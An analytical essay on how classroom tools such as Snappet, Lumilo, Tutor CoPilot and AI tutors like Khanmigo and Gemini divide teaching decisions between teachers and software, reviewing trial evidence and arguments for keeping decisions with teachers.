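Existing tools divide decisions between teacher and software in different ways. Snappet picks problems for students. Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses, shows a teacher which students need help while the class works with a tutoring system. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to human tutors who teach by chat. Another tool, from Carnegie Mellon, helps a teacher pair students up during a lesson.

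| | Who detects | Who diagnoses | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snappet | Software | Software, with a dashboard for the teacher | Teacher sets and teaches the lesson; software picks problems and gives feedback | Teacher, by taking the task back |
| Lumilo | Software, and the teacher by watching the class | Software flags a problem; teacher works out the cause | Tutoring system gives problems and hints; teacher helps individual students | Teacher, by ignoring or reinterpreting an alert |
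| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutor | Human tutor, with AI drawing on the recent chat | AI drafts replies; tutor sends one | Tutor, by editing, replacing or ignoring drafts |
| Pairing tool | Software | Software | Software suggests pairs and tasks; teacher starts and ends the work | Teacher, with some say for students in certain designs |

### Snappet

Snappet is by far the most widely used of the four. According to the OECD chapter, 2,800 Dutch schools (45% of the country's primary schools) and 1,000 schools in Spain used it.

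Snappet matches problems to students with Elo. In the standard method, the expected score E depends on the gap between the student's rating S and the problem's rating P as follows:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((P − S) / 400))

Suppose a student rated 1500 gets a problem rated 1400. (These numbers are illustrative, not Snappet's own settings.) The gap of −100 divided by 400 is −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. With K at 32, a right answer adds 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, while a wrong answer subtracts 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, because it is more surprising. A right answer therefore raises the student's rating to about 1511.5, and the software can keep the difficulty constant by next choosing a problem rated about 1411.5.

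A teacher can choose how hard the problems are only if the company offers that setting. At an expected score of 0.64, a student who does 15 problems will get five or six wrong. If the software instead picks problems about 190 points below the student's rating, the expected score rises to 0.75 and the student will get about four wrong. A teacher might want the easier problems for a class that has lost confidence.

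Elo also treats all wrong answers to the same problem alike. The student loses 20.5 points whether they didn't understand common denominators, misread the question, or were too tired to care. The teacher can tell these causes apart, and Snappet's dashboards are supposed to help by showing the class's progress in real time and how each student is developing.

The evidence on learning is mixed. The OECD chapter reports that one study found better maths results after six months. *Formative assessment in mathematics education*, a systematic review by Maskos, Schulz and colleagues (2025), lists that study as a randomised experiment. Another study found better results in maths and marginally better ones in spelling after a year, but research over several years produced what the chapter calls "diverse findings". Molenaar wrote the chapter and co-wrote the one-year and multi-year studies, so the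 less favourable findings come from a supporter of the approach.

All three studies compared Snappet with other teaching, such as similar paper-based methods, so they tested the combined effect of instant feedback, matched problems, dashboards and whatever teachers did with them. An early gain could come from the feedback alone. To find out whether the division of work matters, researchers have to keep the software the same and change what the teacher can see or do.

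### Lumilo

The Lumilo experiment divided the work between teacher and software. When every student in a class works through a different sequence of problems, the teacher loses track of who is doing what. Holstein and Aleven asked teachers which "superpowers" they would want in such a lesson. Teachers said they learn a lot from students' faces and posture, so a useful tool would have to let them keep watching the class. The researchers showed the information about students' work through a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that displays images over the wearer's view.

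A teacher wearing Lumilo sees icons floating above students' heads. For example, a red question mark means that a student seems unlikely to master certain skills with the software's help alone. The teacher can open a view that shows those skills and some of the student's recent errors. These examples were important because teachers used them to second-guess the software's diagnosis and look for a deeper cause.

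In one trial lesson, Lumilo alerted a teacher that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student had just been through a break-up, so the teacher offered a day off from maths. The software detected the change in behaviour in a busy room, but only the teacher could find the reason and decide that maths was not the priority.

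After pilot lessons with 14 teachers and 304 students, Holstein and Aleven ran an experiment in 18 middle-school classes taught by eight teachers. They randomly assigned the classes to three conditions, balancing them within each teacher:

- The teacher walked around the class as usual, without glasses.
- The teacher wore a reduced version of the glasses, which could show any student's screen from a distance but gave no analysis.
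- The teacher wore the full version, with alerts and details of each student's difficulties.

In all three, students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked for two lessons with a tutoring system called Lynnette, and then took another 15-minute test. Of the 343 students, 57 missed at least one day, which left 286 for the analysis.

Students learned more when their teacher had the full version of the glasses than when the teacher had the reduced version or no glasses. The comparison with the reduced version is more informative because it separates the value of the analysis from the novelty of the headset. The reduced version seems to have helped a little too. Tes, a British education magazine, reported that students were less likely to game the program even when the glasses showed only basic data, and that the researchers thought knowing the teacher was watching might have motivated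 them.

The alerts also led teachers with the full version to spend much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test, and those students gained more than similar students in the other classes. Students with high scores did about as well in every condition. In the pilots, the average visit to a student lasted 24 seconds. A teacher who did nothing else for 45 minutes could make about 110 such visits, or four for each student in a class of 28, so it makes sense that choosing the right students had an effect.

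This is good evidence that a teacher with better information adds something to a tutoring system, at least over two lessons on one topic. The teachers had all taught maths for at least five years and had used tutoring software before, so newer teachers might get less out of the alerts. The headset was also a prototype, which The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers* described as too heavy to wear for long and not ready for market. The US Institute of Education Sciences has since given Carnegie Mellon almost $2 million to build and pilot a successor, Lumilo 2, by June 2027, according to its *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024).

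### Tutor CoPilot

Tutor CoPilot helps tutors decide how to respond to a student, whereas Lumilo only tells teachers whom to help. It works inside the chat window of FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors teach maths online. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button. The program then removes the names it detects, sends the ten most recent messages and the lesson topic to OpenAI's GPT-4, and returns three possible replies, each based on a different teaching strategy. The instructions to GPT-4 are based on the reasoning that experienced teachers described aloud while responding to mistakes. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new one, switch to another strategy such as a simpler question or a worked example, or ignore the suggestions.

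If a student answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3, for instance, a hurried tutor might type "Please try again". A better reply would ask whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2, which shows the student that something has gone wrong without giving away the answer.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the program with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 who had fallen behind in maths. A random half of the tutors had access to the program for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The main outcome was whether students passed the exit ticket, a short test they had to pass before moving on to the next lesson. They passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had access and 62% of sessions with tutors who did not.

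Tutors used the program in about 29% of the sessions in which they could have. If access helps only when the tutor uses the program, the whole four-point gain came from those sessions, which implies a gain of about 14 points (4 ÷ 0.29) where tutors used it. Tutors with access also got some extra training, which could account for part of the gain, but Wang and colleagues expect the training to have had little effect.

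The gain was larger for weaker tutors. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% among tutors rated lowest for quality, and from 61% to 68% among the least experienced. Both groups caught up with the better tutors who did not have the program. This fits the argument for complementarity, since someone who already knows what to ask has less to gain from a suggestion. But the difference between groups is less certain than the overall effect. The estimated extra gain for low-rated tutors, compared with high-rated ones, is about six points with a standard error of 3.6, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

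The chats partly explain the results. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise, each a difference of roughly 10%. In interviews, tutors said they liked the explanations but sometimes had to simplify them because they were "too smart" for the grade. The tutoring therefore still depended partly on the tutors' knowledge of the student.

Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on end-of-year maths tests. But students usually had a different tutor from one session to the next, and few had much contact with the program, so the trial was very unlikely to detect an effect on their yearly results. The researchers estimate that a full year of the program might add 0.024 SD. That is a tiny effect, but the program costs only about $20 per tutor per year. The researchers compare this with coaching for schoolteachers, which costs at least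 $4,800 per teacher. One of the two lead authors worked part-time for FEV Tutor to build the program into its platform.

Tutor CoPilot gives no AI reply unless the tutor acts first. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* contrasts it with a trial by Google and Eedi Labs in which AI wrote the replies and tutors approved or edited them. Both count as hybrid, but only the trial had AI write replies by default.

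### Sharing decisions with students

Students have had little say in any of these arrangements. This is harder to overlook with the Carnegie Mellon pairing tool, because people tend to have opinions about whom they work with. Students practise equations alone in one tutoring system, and the teacher can move two of them to another, where one solves problems and the other acts as tutor while the software supplies hints. The pairing tool estimates each student's skills with Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method used in Cognitive Tutor, and suggests pairs and tasks based on the gap between students' skills and who is struggling. The teacher decides whether and when to follow the suggestions.

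A single pairing therefore involves several decisions, and one person can make a proposal for another to decide on. In *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how teachers and students would like to share these decisions. Two teachers and three students helped generate ideas, and then 15 other teachers and 10 other students ranked 34 designs presented as storyboards.

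| Decision | Teachers' favourite | Students' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | Students signal that they are ready and the teacher starts | Same |
| Partner and role | Teacher picks the partner and the student picks the role | Teacher picks the partner |
| Task | Teacher proposes three and students choose one | Students propose three and the teacher chooses one |
| How to end | Software saves the work so that students can resume later | Same |
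| Future pairs | Teacher and students rate the work, and the software forms pairs | Teacher forms pairs using data on earlier work |

The students' lowest-ranked option was choosing their own partners, tasks or starting time without the teacher, because they expected friends to pick each other and get nothing done. Teachers were more willing than students to give students a say in partners, since students know about friendships and quarrels that a teacher may miss. But the teachers ranked a right to reject partners last.

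The last row shows that people can easily give away more control than they intend. One teacher liked to hear from students but preferred to make the final decision. Yet the design that teachers ranked first, as described, leaves that decision to the software, which forms the pairs from everyone's ratings. A teacher may think of the ratings as only advice.

Yang and colleagues recommend that teachers give more guidance at the beginning and allow students more freedom once they have some experience of the task to base their requests on. That is a sensible starting point for a design, but the study measured preferences in one-hour video calls. It can't show whether students learn more when they choose the task, or whether a teacher with 14 pairs could answer all their proposals.

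### When "hybrid" means something

Because these arrangements differ so much, critics can fairly object that "hybrid" describes almost any product. Even Alpha has adults who watch the data and step in. Holstein and colleagues say that almost any real case will combine several of their categories. If a dashboard is enough to make a product hybrid, a school cannot tell from the word who is in control.

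A better approach is to look at one decision at a time and ask whether the teacher could really have changed it. For example, Math Garden, a Dutch practice program for primary schools, gives students between 8 and 20 seconds to answer each question. Susanne de Mooij, who studies learning technology at Radboud University, told Bates that teachers want to be able to switch the time limit off because the pressure is too much for some children. They can't, because the algorithm uses speed as well as accuracy to estimate ability. These teachers can see the problem and have a good reason to act, but their only override is to stop using the program.

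Control over a decision is real if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the teacher find out about the decision while it still matters?
- Can the teacher change it without giving up the rest of the software?
- Does the teacher have enough time and information to judge it?
- Does the change last, or will the software reverse it at the next opportunity?

Tutor CoPilot does well on these questions because nothing reaches the student until the tutor sends it. But a suggestion is of little use once the conversation has moved on, and in the first pilot the program took more than 30 seconds to respond, which frustrated tutors.

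With Snappet, the teacher has real control over the topic and over who gets another explanation, but only nominal control over each of the 420 problems in a lesson, because nobody could review them all. This division can still be good if the teacher chose to hand over those small decisions and can take them back. It becomes misleading when a school or company points to the teacher as a safeguard for choices the teacher never sees.

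Lumilo gives teachers real control over their own time, but less control over the information the tutoring system uses. The teacher who learned about the break-up could excuse the student from maths, but a tutoring system that records only the missing work might count it as a sign of weak skills. Holstein and colleagues list software that lets teachers enter this kind of information as a future possibility.

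Giving teachers more options would not necessarily give them more control. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), a position paper on AI in education, warns against AI that floods teachers with data or displaces their judgement, and a program that required teachers to approve every problem could do both. Yang and colleagues likewise note that too many options can slow a lesson down. Designers of a hybrid arrangement therefore have to choose which few decisions to present to the teacher, and that choice determines much of what the teacher can control.

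## The case for keeping every teaching decision with the teacher

The argument for stopping at level 1 is that the surest way for teachers to keep control of a decision is never to hand it to software. Software could record what students do, estimate what they know and draft suggestions, but a teacher would choose everything that reaches a student. This rule would allow Lumilo's alerts and Tutor CoPilot's drafts, but not Snappet's automatic choice of problems.

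Under this rule, a class of 28 might work through three sets of problems, where Snappet would have given each student a different one. Supporters of level 1 therefore need reasons that outweigh a closer match between students and tasks. They have four: teaching involves choosing among purposes, teachers respond to students as persons, somebody has to be answerable, and small delegations add up.

### Choosing among purposes

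Software that picks the best next task needs a measure of "best", usually progress in the subject. The educational philosopher Gert Biesta denies that any such measure can settle what a teacher should do. Biesta, in *What is Education For?*, distinguishes three domains of purpose:

- *Qualification* gives students knowledge, skills and dispositions that enable them to do things.
- *Socialisation* introduces them to traditions and ways of living, such as those of a culture or a profession.
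- *Subjectification* is Biesta's word for becoming a person who acts with initiative and responsibility, and isn't merely the object of what others do.

Teaching affects all three at once, and they can conflict. A student who finishes the fractions problems early could do harder ones, help a classmate, or plan some work alone. The harder problems may raise the student's score the most, but they are the best choice only if the score matters most for this student at the moment.

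Biesta gives the example of homework, which the education researcher John Hattie has reported evidence does little for achievement. Biesta argues that it may still be worth setting, because students can learn to take responsibility by doing a task out of the teacher's sight. Methods matter too, since students learn from how adults treat them. Paying students for good results might improve the results, but Biesta asks whether schools want to send the message that payment conveys. Alpha's test prizes raise the same question, which schools can't answer by measuring growth.

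In *Why "What Works" Won't Work*, Biesta (2007) argues that evidence-based practice narrows decisions to questions of effectiveness and gives fewer people a part in them. Biesta was writing about education policy, but adaptive software also fits that description well, because it chooses tasks by their expected effect on a measure that its designers picked.

Software can pursue several goals at once, say 70% progress in maths and 30% cooperation with classmates, but somebody has to set those weights, and Biesta holds that the right balance differs between students and over time. This is a strong argument against letting software decide the purpose of a student's week, but a much weaker one against letting it make small decisions. Once a teacher has decided that a student should practise fractions for ten minutes, choosing between a problem rated 1400 and one rated 1420 involves hardly any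 conflict of purposes.

### What professional judgement involves

Biesta argues that teachers have to judge what to aim for in each domain, how to balance the aims, what to give up for now, and which way of teaching suits the aim. These judgements belong to the teacher because every situation is partly new, so no protocol fully covers them. Even "adapt the work to each student" is not a safe general rule, since nurses learning to wash their hands all need to do it in the same prescribed way.

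Teachers also draw on more evidence than a record of answers. *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* (Doucet, 2026), a report for the union federation Education International, describes three sources: what students produce, what the teacher observes, and what comes out in conversation. Armand Doucet, a Canadian teacher and vice-principal, argues that the last two matter more now that AI can produce essays and reports.

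Suppose a ten-year-old in the fractions class gets two problems wrong. With the earlier settings for Bayesian knowledge tracing, the estimated probability that the student knows how to find a common denominator falls from 0.30 to 0.12. The estimate is right. The student's grandmother died last week, and the student missed the lessons that explained the method.

The teacher now has a correct diagnosis and even knows the cause, but several responses are still reasonable:

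- Explain the method again today, before the student falls further behind.
- Give the student easier problems, so that something goes well this week.
- Ask a friend to work with the student.
- Put fractions off until next week.
- Treat the student like everyone else, because an ordinary lesson may be a relief.

To choose, the teacher might consider whether the student wants to talk, what the family has told the school, how the student usually copes with setbacks, and how much of next week's work depends on fractions. Two students with the same record and the same loss might need opposite responses. A choice made for good reasons is still professional judgement, even if it turns out to be wrong and the teacher may have to change course the next day.

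When Lumilo flagged the student who had been through a break-up, the teacher learned a fact that the software lacked. More facts would not settle how to respond to the bereaved student. A chatbot given the news of the death could list the same five responses and might well recommend a sensible one, which level 1 would allow. But choosing one means deciding what matters most for this child this week, and supporters of level 1 want a person who knows the child to do that.

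### Noticing a person

Punya Mishra, a professor at Arizona State University, thinks the promise of an AI tutor for every student depends on seeing learning as the transfer of information and the teacher as a delivery system that a faster, more patient machine can improve on. In Education International's *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), Mishra responds with memories of two teachers. Mrs. Sehgal, who taught him science in fourth grade in New Delhi, noticed his interest in the subject and took the trouble to tell his mother. He began to think he could be a scientist, which influenced his choices for years. In *John Dewey, Mrs. Sehgal & R.K. Joshi* (2026), Mishra recalls that the other teacher, the typographer R. K. Joshi, kept a blade wrapped in paper in his wallet and one morning used it to teach a whole class, without speaking, what it means to be a designer.

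Both memories come from one successful academic, so they show that such teaching happens but not how often. Teachers also overlook students, or notice them and draw the wrong conclusion. Mrs. Sehgal could have noticed the same interest in a class where software chose the practice problems.

To argue for level 1 from Mishra's essay, supporters need to show that teachers notice less when software makes the small decisions. Doucet suggests why this might be so. Teachers notice the hesitation behind a correct answer, or the shame behind avoidance, while they are questioning and coaching, so they have fewer chances to notice if software takes over those exchanges. That is plausible when software gives feedback, but less so when it chooses a worksheet. The Lumilo experiment also showed that software can direct a teacher's attention to students who need it, even while a tutoring system handles the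 practice.

Teachers sometimes notice that it is better not to help. Poh (2026), in *When Not to Help*, observed ten teacher-student pairs as the students learned Figma, a design program. The teachers could take control of the student's screen, but they held back from such precise help when it would have undermined learning. Software can also withhold help, as Khanmigo does with answers, so restraint alone doesn't require a human.

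Knowledge of particular students may be harder to replace. In a study by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, seven middle-school maths teachers used ChatGPT to adapt word problems to their students' interests and repeatedly had to correct the results. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* reports that problems about video games in general did not interest students, but one about a specific game did. Software that knew the students better might close this gap. In a 2024 Hopelab survey that Doucet cites, 41% of Americans aged 14 to 22 already believed AI would understand their feelings better than a human would.

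### Someone who can answer

Even if software can explain to a parent why a grieving child had to do fractions, someone still has to listen to the parent's objection and have the power to change what the child does the next day.

Doucet argues that accountability stays with people as long as AI only informs their judgement, but "often evaporates" when AI replaces it. His example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used in 2020 to adjust the A-level grades teachers had proposed. It lowered nearly 40% of them, and students from poorer backgrounds were twice as likely to lose out. Doucet says responsibility for the harm remained diffuse. This is only partly fair, since the government dropped the algorithm's grades within days and the head of Ofqual resigned. But the government and Ofqual's head answered for the system as a whole, and a student with a lowered grade still couldn't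 go to anyone who had looked at their work and decided it deserved less.

This argument doesn't require a teacher to make every decision, however. Doctors answer for the drugs they prescribe although they didn't develop them. Similarly, a teacher who understands how Snappet selects problems, and can switch the selection off, can answer for using it. The argument does count against software like Math Garden, whose time limit teachers cannot turn off.

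Level 1 also doesn't guarantee that teachers answer to the right people. Biesta (2013) cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that accountability systems tend to focus on indicators that are easy to measure and control. A dashboard makes no decisions, but if a head teacher judges staff by how many students it marks in red, teachers will start working to improve that number instead of answering to students and parents.

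### How small delegations add up

Neil Selwyn, who studies education and technology at Monash University in Australia, asks what automation does to teaching as a profession. According to its abstract, his book *Should Robots Replace Teachers?* moves the debate beyond what AI can do and into values, judgements and politics. In a review of the book, Longman (2019) explains that machine learning can automate judgements that used to depend on teachers' accumulated wisdom, which may diminish their expertise in both knowledge and relationships.

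Teachers can lose control in steps that each seem harmless. A school might let software choose the problems one year, mark the work the next, and set the pace the year after. Each step saves time, but by the end the teacher mostly supervises, and the school has less reason to hire someone who can plan a lesson. Nobody decided that teachers should have less authority, and no single teacher can easily get it back. Doucet warns that a profession which keeps delegating "may become faster while becoming thinner", and reports that teachers in Alberta already say they do less designing and more repairing of machine-made material.

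But automating a task, in some cases without any supervision, can increase people's control over their work if it frees time for something better. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its summary of a workshop where researchers debated whether efficiency gains from AI necessarily reduce human reflection. If AI writes the feedback, for example, a teacher can spend the time saved helping students use it. This depends on whether schools let teachers keep that time or employ fewer teachers.

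### Where teacher unions and UNESCO stand

The main teacher organisations accept automation on certain conditions. Education International represents more than 33 million education workers in 180 countries and territories. Its 2024 congress resolution, *Technology, artificial intelligence and the future of the teaching profession*, supports new technologies wherever they help members of the profession. It also states that nothing can replace the relationship between student and educator, and makes teachers' autonomy a precondition for using technology well.

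Scotland has come closest to a level 1 rule. Under the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, guidance written with the Educational Institute of Scotland, a teaching union, AI "must not make decisions on behalf of teachers or schools". Teachers may decide whether, when and how to use AI. But the guidance also allows AI to assess students' progress with teacher oversight, and it is unclear whether a program that picks the next maths problem is making a decision on the teacher's behalf. Schools have no statutory duty to follow the guidance, as the Scottish Government's *AI guidance for schools* acknowledges.

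American unions also accept AI with conditions. In 2024, nearly 7,000 delegates of the National Education Association approved a policy statement on AI, and the union's president called equitable, fair and safe use essential (NEA, 2024). The American Federation of Teachers has signed a safety standard with Microsoft, which funds the union's AI academy. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the arrangement as a conflict of interest. American unions also objected that Google undermined democratic decision-making when it reportedly told schools to adopt its AI tools or lose its search and education services, according to Education International's *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026).

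The European Trade Union Committee for Education likewise accepts that AI can support teaching and administration, but it raises concerns about workload, data protection and professional autonomy (ETUCE, 2026). UNESCO, the UN's education agency, treats education as a public good. According to Doucet, it has repeatedly found that claims about AI's "potential" go beyond the evidence. This finding calls for caution but doesn't amount to rejecting automation.

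These positions don't correspond exactly to the six levels. Doucet approves of Molenaar's hybrid arrangements, which can go up to level 3, but wants schools to ban emotion recognition and attention monitoring, even though a level 1 dashboard could include both. Selwyn also sees a place for AI in education. Longman quotes his call for "distinctly non-human forms of AI-driven technologies" there, designed around what machines can do rather than to imitate a teacher.

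### Uneven teaching and missing teachers

Carl Hendrick's objection that teaching quality varies within schools applies to level 1. A teacher might mistake a grieving student's blank page for laziness, and keeping the decision with that teacher would let the bad judgement stand. Doucet himself notes that governments turned to standardised tests partly to reduce human bias.

Supporters can defend variation that comes from good judgement, since different students need different things, but not variation without a good reason. Their stronger argument is Tutor CoPilot, which seemed to help weaker tutors most even though tutors decided what to send. Software can therefore improve weak teaching without taking it over, but only when people accept the help, and tutors didn't use the program in most sessions. A school that stops at level 1 will have to use training and management to deal with teachers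 who ignore good advice, and some students will be worse off in the meantime.

Shortages are a bigger problem, because level 1 assumes that there is a teacher to inform. According to Doucet, UNESCO projects a shortage of nearly 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030. *AI in Education #6*, on the blog of the maths software company Eedi, reports an argument from Dan Meyer, a critic of AI tutors. He says higher pay and smaller classes also address such problems and have a good record, but people rule them out because they cost money. He has a point about what governments should do over ten years, but it doesn't help a student who has no physics teacher this September. If only a qualified teacher may make teaching decisions, that student has nobody qualified to make them.

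Supporters could allow software to teach in such schools until teachers arrive, but the arrangement risks becoming permanent for poorer students. Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, expects every child to have an AI tutor soon, but not necessarily a human one. Koopman (2026), in *Not everyone who teaches is a teacher*, asks whether a plan to put AI robot tutors in 23,000 South African schools would narrow the gap between rich and poor.

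### If software taught as well as people

Selwyn wants educators to discuss which parts of teaching should stay human no matter how capable technology becomes, according to EdSurge's *Should Robots Replace Teachers?* (2021). That question would remain even if students learned as much from software as from good teachers, and the software responded just as sensibly to a bereaved child.

Software that performed as well as a teacher would not weaken the argument from answerability, which does not depend on performance. It would not weaken Biesta's argument either. Someone must decide what counts as good before calling software "as good" as a teacher, and equal test scores would not settle that question.

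The argument from noticing would lose most of its force, since much of it concerns things that people currently do better than AI. Part of it might remain, because Mrs. Sehgal had a room full of children and chose to speak to one boy's mother, and her attention may have meant more to him because she could have given it to others. Whether students would miss this is partly an empirical question, and the Hopelab survey suggests that some might not.

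Better lessons would no longer be a reason to protect teachers' professional standing. There would still be a reason to protect it if schools need people with enough authority to set purposes and be accountable for them, so the argument from professional standing would depend on the other two arguments.

The two remaining arguments require that a person decide whether the grieving student should be doing fractions at all, but the teacher doesn't have to choose each of the 420 problems in a lesson.

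## What students gain or lose when the teacher's part changes

Supporters of high automation, of hybrid arrangements and of level 1 all argue, in part, that students would learn more under their approach. If students learned equally well whoever chose their 420 problems, a school could decide who chooses on other grounds, such as cost or accountability. In 2026 researchers published several randomised trials of AI tutors in schools and universities, with teachers in quite different roles. The results range from a clear gain to an apparent loss, but who held control is only one of many possible reasons for the differences.

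### When teachers lead the lesson

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used Google's chatbot Gemini in lessons that they planned and led themselves. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the 48 maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the other 24 had ordinary lessons. In Guided Learning, Gemini mostly asks questions and gives hints.

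Teachers set the objectives for each Gemini lesson and wrote prompts to get students started. In class, they introduced the objectives, had students work through the material in pairs with Gemini, then led a discussion and summed up. This is level 2 because the teachers handed one task to Gemini (explaining and giving feedback during the pair work) and organised everything else.

Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations (SD) more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. An outside company wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

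Students who were stronger at the start gained more, with the effect about 0.2 SD larger for each SD a student was ahead. If that relationship is linear, a student one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a student one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Having a teacher in charge was not enough to make the tool work for students who were behind, whereas Lumilo's alerts mainly helped those students.

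Google and Fab AI, its partner in the trial, write that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's. That is plausible, but the trial can't show it, because a teacher led the lesson in every class that used Gemini. The trial also can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the pair work and planned discussions that came with it. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, so training alone can't explain the results.

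A maths practice website called Goblins divides the work in a similar way. Teachers choose the problems and can upload their own, while an AI tutor helps students with each step. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its use by 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, and these students scored 0.11 SD higher in maths at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so those who used it more may simply have been more motivated. Barshay suggests that teachers' control over assignments may have helped get students working. Even so, only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software.

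### When students have to ask for help

Students in the Tennessee trial practised far more than that, but they seldom talked to the AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 middle schools over two school years. Students who were behind in maths already had a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of about four to eight, led by a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its chatbot, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual sessions.

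Khan Academy used each student's latest test scores to set a series of skills to master. The teacher ran the session, followed progress on a dashboard, and could change a student's placement. This is roughly level 3, since the software chose the tasks, gave feedback along the way, and set much of the pace.

The gain was about 0.06 SD per school year, or 0.08 in the second year, when students practised more. These averages include students who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for students who took part throughout the second year. Sal Khan explains why he prefers this number in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It measures what a student gains from a full year of sessions, and it is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit. A school district deciding whether to adopt the program for whole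 grades should expect a gain closer to the lower figures.

Either way, the chatbot may have contributed little. The gain per hour was close to what earlier research had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Records from 563 students in the second year suggest why:

- 96% of students sent Khanmigo at least one message.
- The median student wrote to it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
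- About 15% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or low-effort replies such as "idk".

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open automatically on each exercise page. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, so having to click to open the chat was probably not what had kept students from using it. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

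This weakens the argument that software can help every student at the moment of a mistake. Khanmigo could have helped, but only if the student wanted it to, whereas a teacher who sees a student stuck can walk over without being asked.

### A fall in grades that is hard to explain

At the University of Maryland, students used an AI tutor even less, but their grades appeared to fall. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial from autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They randomly assigned half of the instructors to add a virtual study assistant to their courses. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered questions using materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could switch it from giving answers to guiding students towards them. This is level 2 by design, because the instructor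 still ran the course and delegated only answering questions.

Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all comparisons, including those between courses that were only similar, the difference was 0.29 SD, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation college students.

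Brendan Bartanen, a professor of education, doubts that the assistant caused this. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he notes that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and maths courses. He would expect a tool used this little to have no measurable effect, so he finds the large negative result implausible on its face.

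A quick calculation supports him. If the assistant harmed only the 15% of students who used it, an average loss of 0.29 SD across all students means that each user would have lost about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That loss is nearly as large as the gain Bloom reported for expert tutoring, and many of these students opened the tool only once.

The loss could have had another cause, for instance if instructors offered less help because they assumed the assistant would provide it. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences in how they taught or marked could also have affected the averages. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026) that "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has put off a wider launch.

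The trial provides more evidence about teacher control than about grades. Instructors could decide how the assistant responded, but only two ended the term with it set to guide students. Almost all the instructors therefore left this important teaching decision to the company's or university's default setting. About three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

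### What a person adds to an AI tutor

Comparing similar students who are helped by a person or a program measures the human contribution more directly. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge made this comparison with students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. They randomly assigned the students a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search for two sets of difficult maths questions. According to Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, students reported an easier time with the human tutor. Ennion and McLellan conclude that an AI tutor may keep students engaged without giving all the support a human tutor can.

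Similarly, an announcement from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. On the six levels, this compares level 0 with something like level 4, but the human at level 0 is a private tutor with one student. A school with one teacher for 28 students has different options, so the result is little help in deciding how that teacher should share decisions with software.

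Ennion and McLellan also concentrated on students' effort and their responses to difficulty. An easier time is not necessarily better for learning.

Stanford University's SCALE Initiative reviewed the evidence in August 2026. Its brief, *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, arranges tutoring programs by how much human contact students have. The National Student Support Accelerator (2026), which produced the brief with SCALE, summarises the evidence as follows:

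| Type of tutoring | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | Robust, with more than 60 studies | Highly effective |
| Human tutor with AI support | Emerging | Potentially equal or better |
| AI only | Emerging | Unknown |

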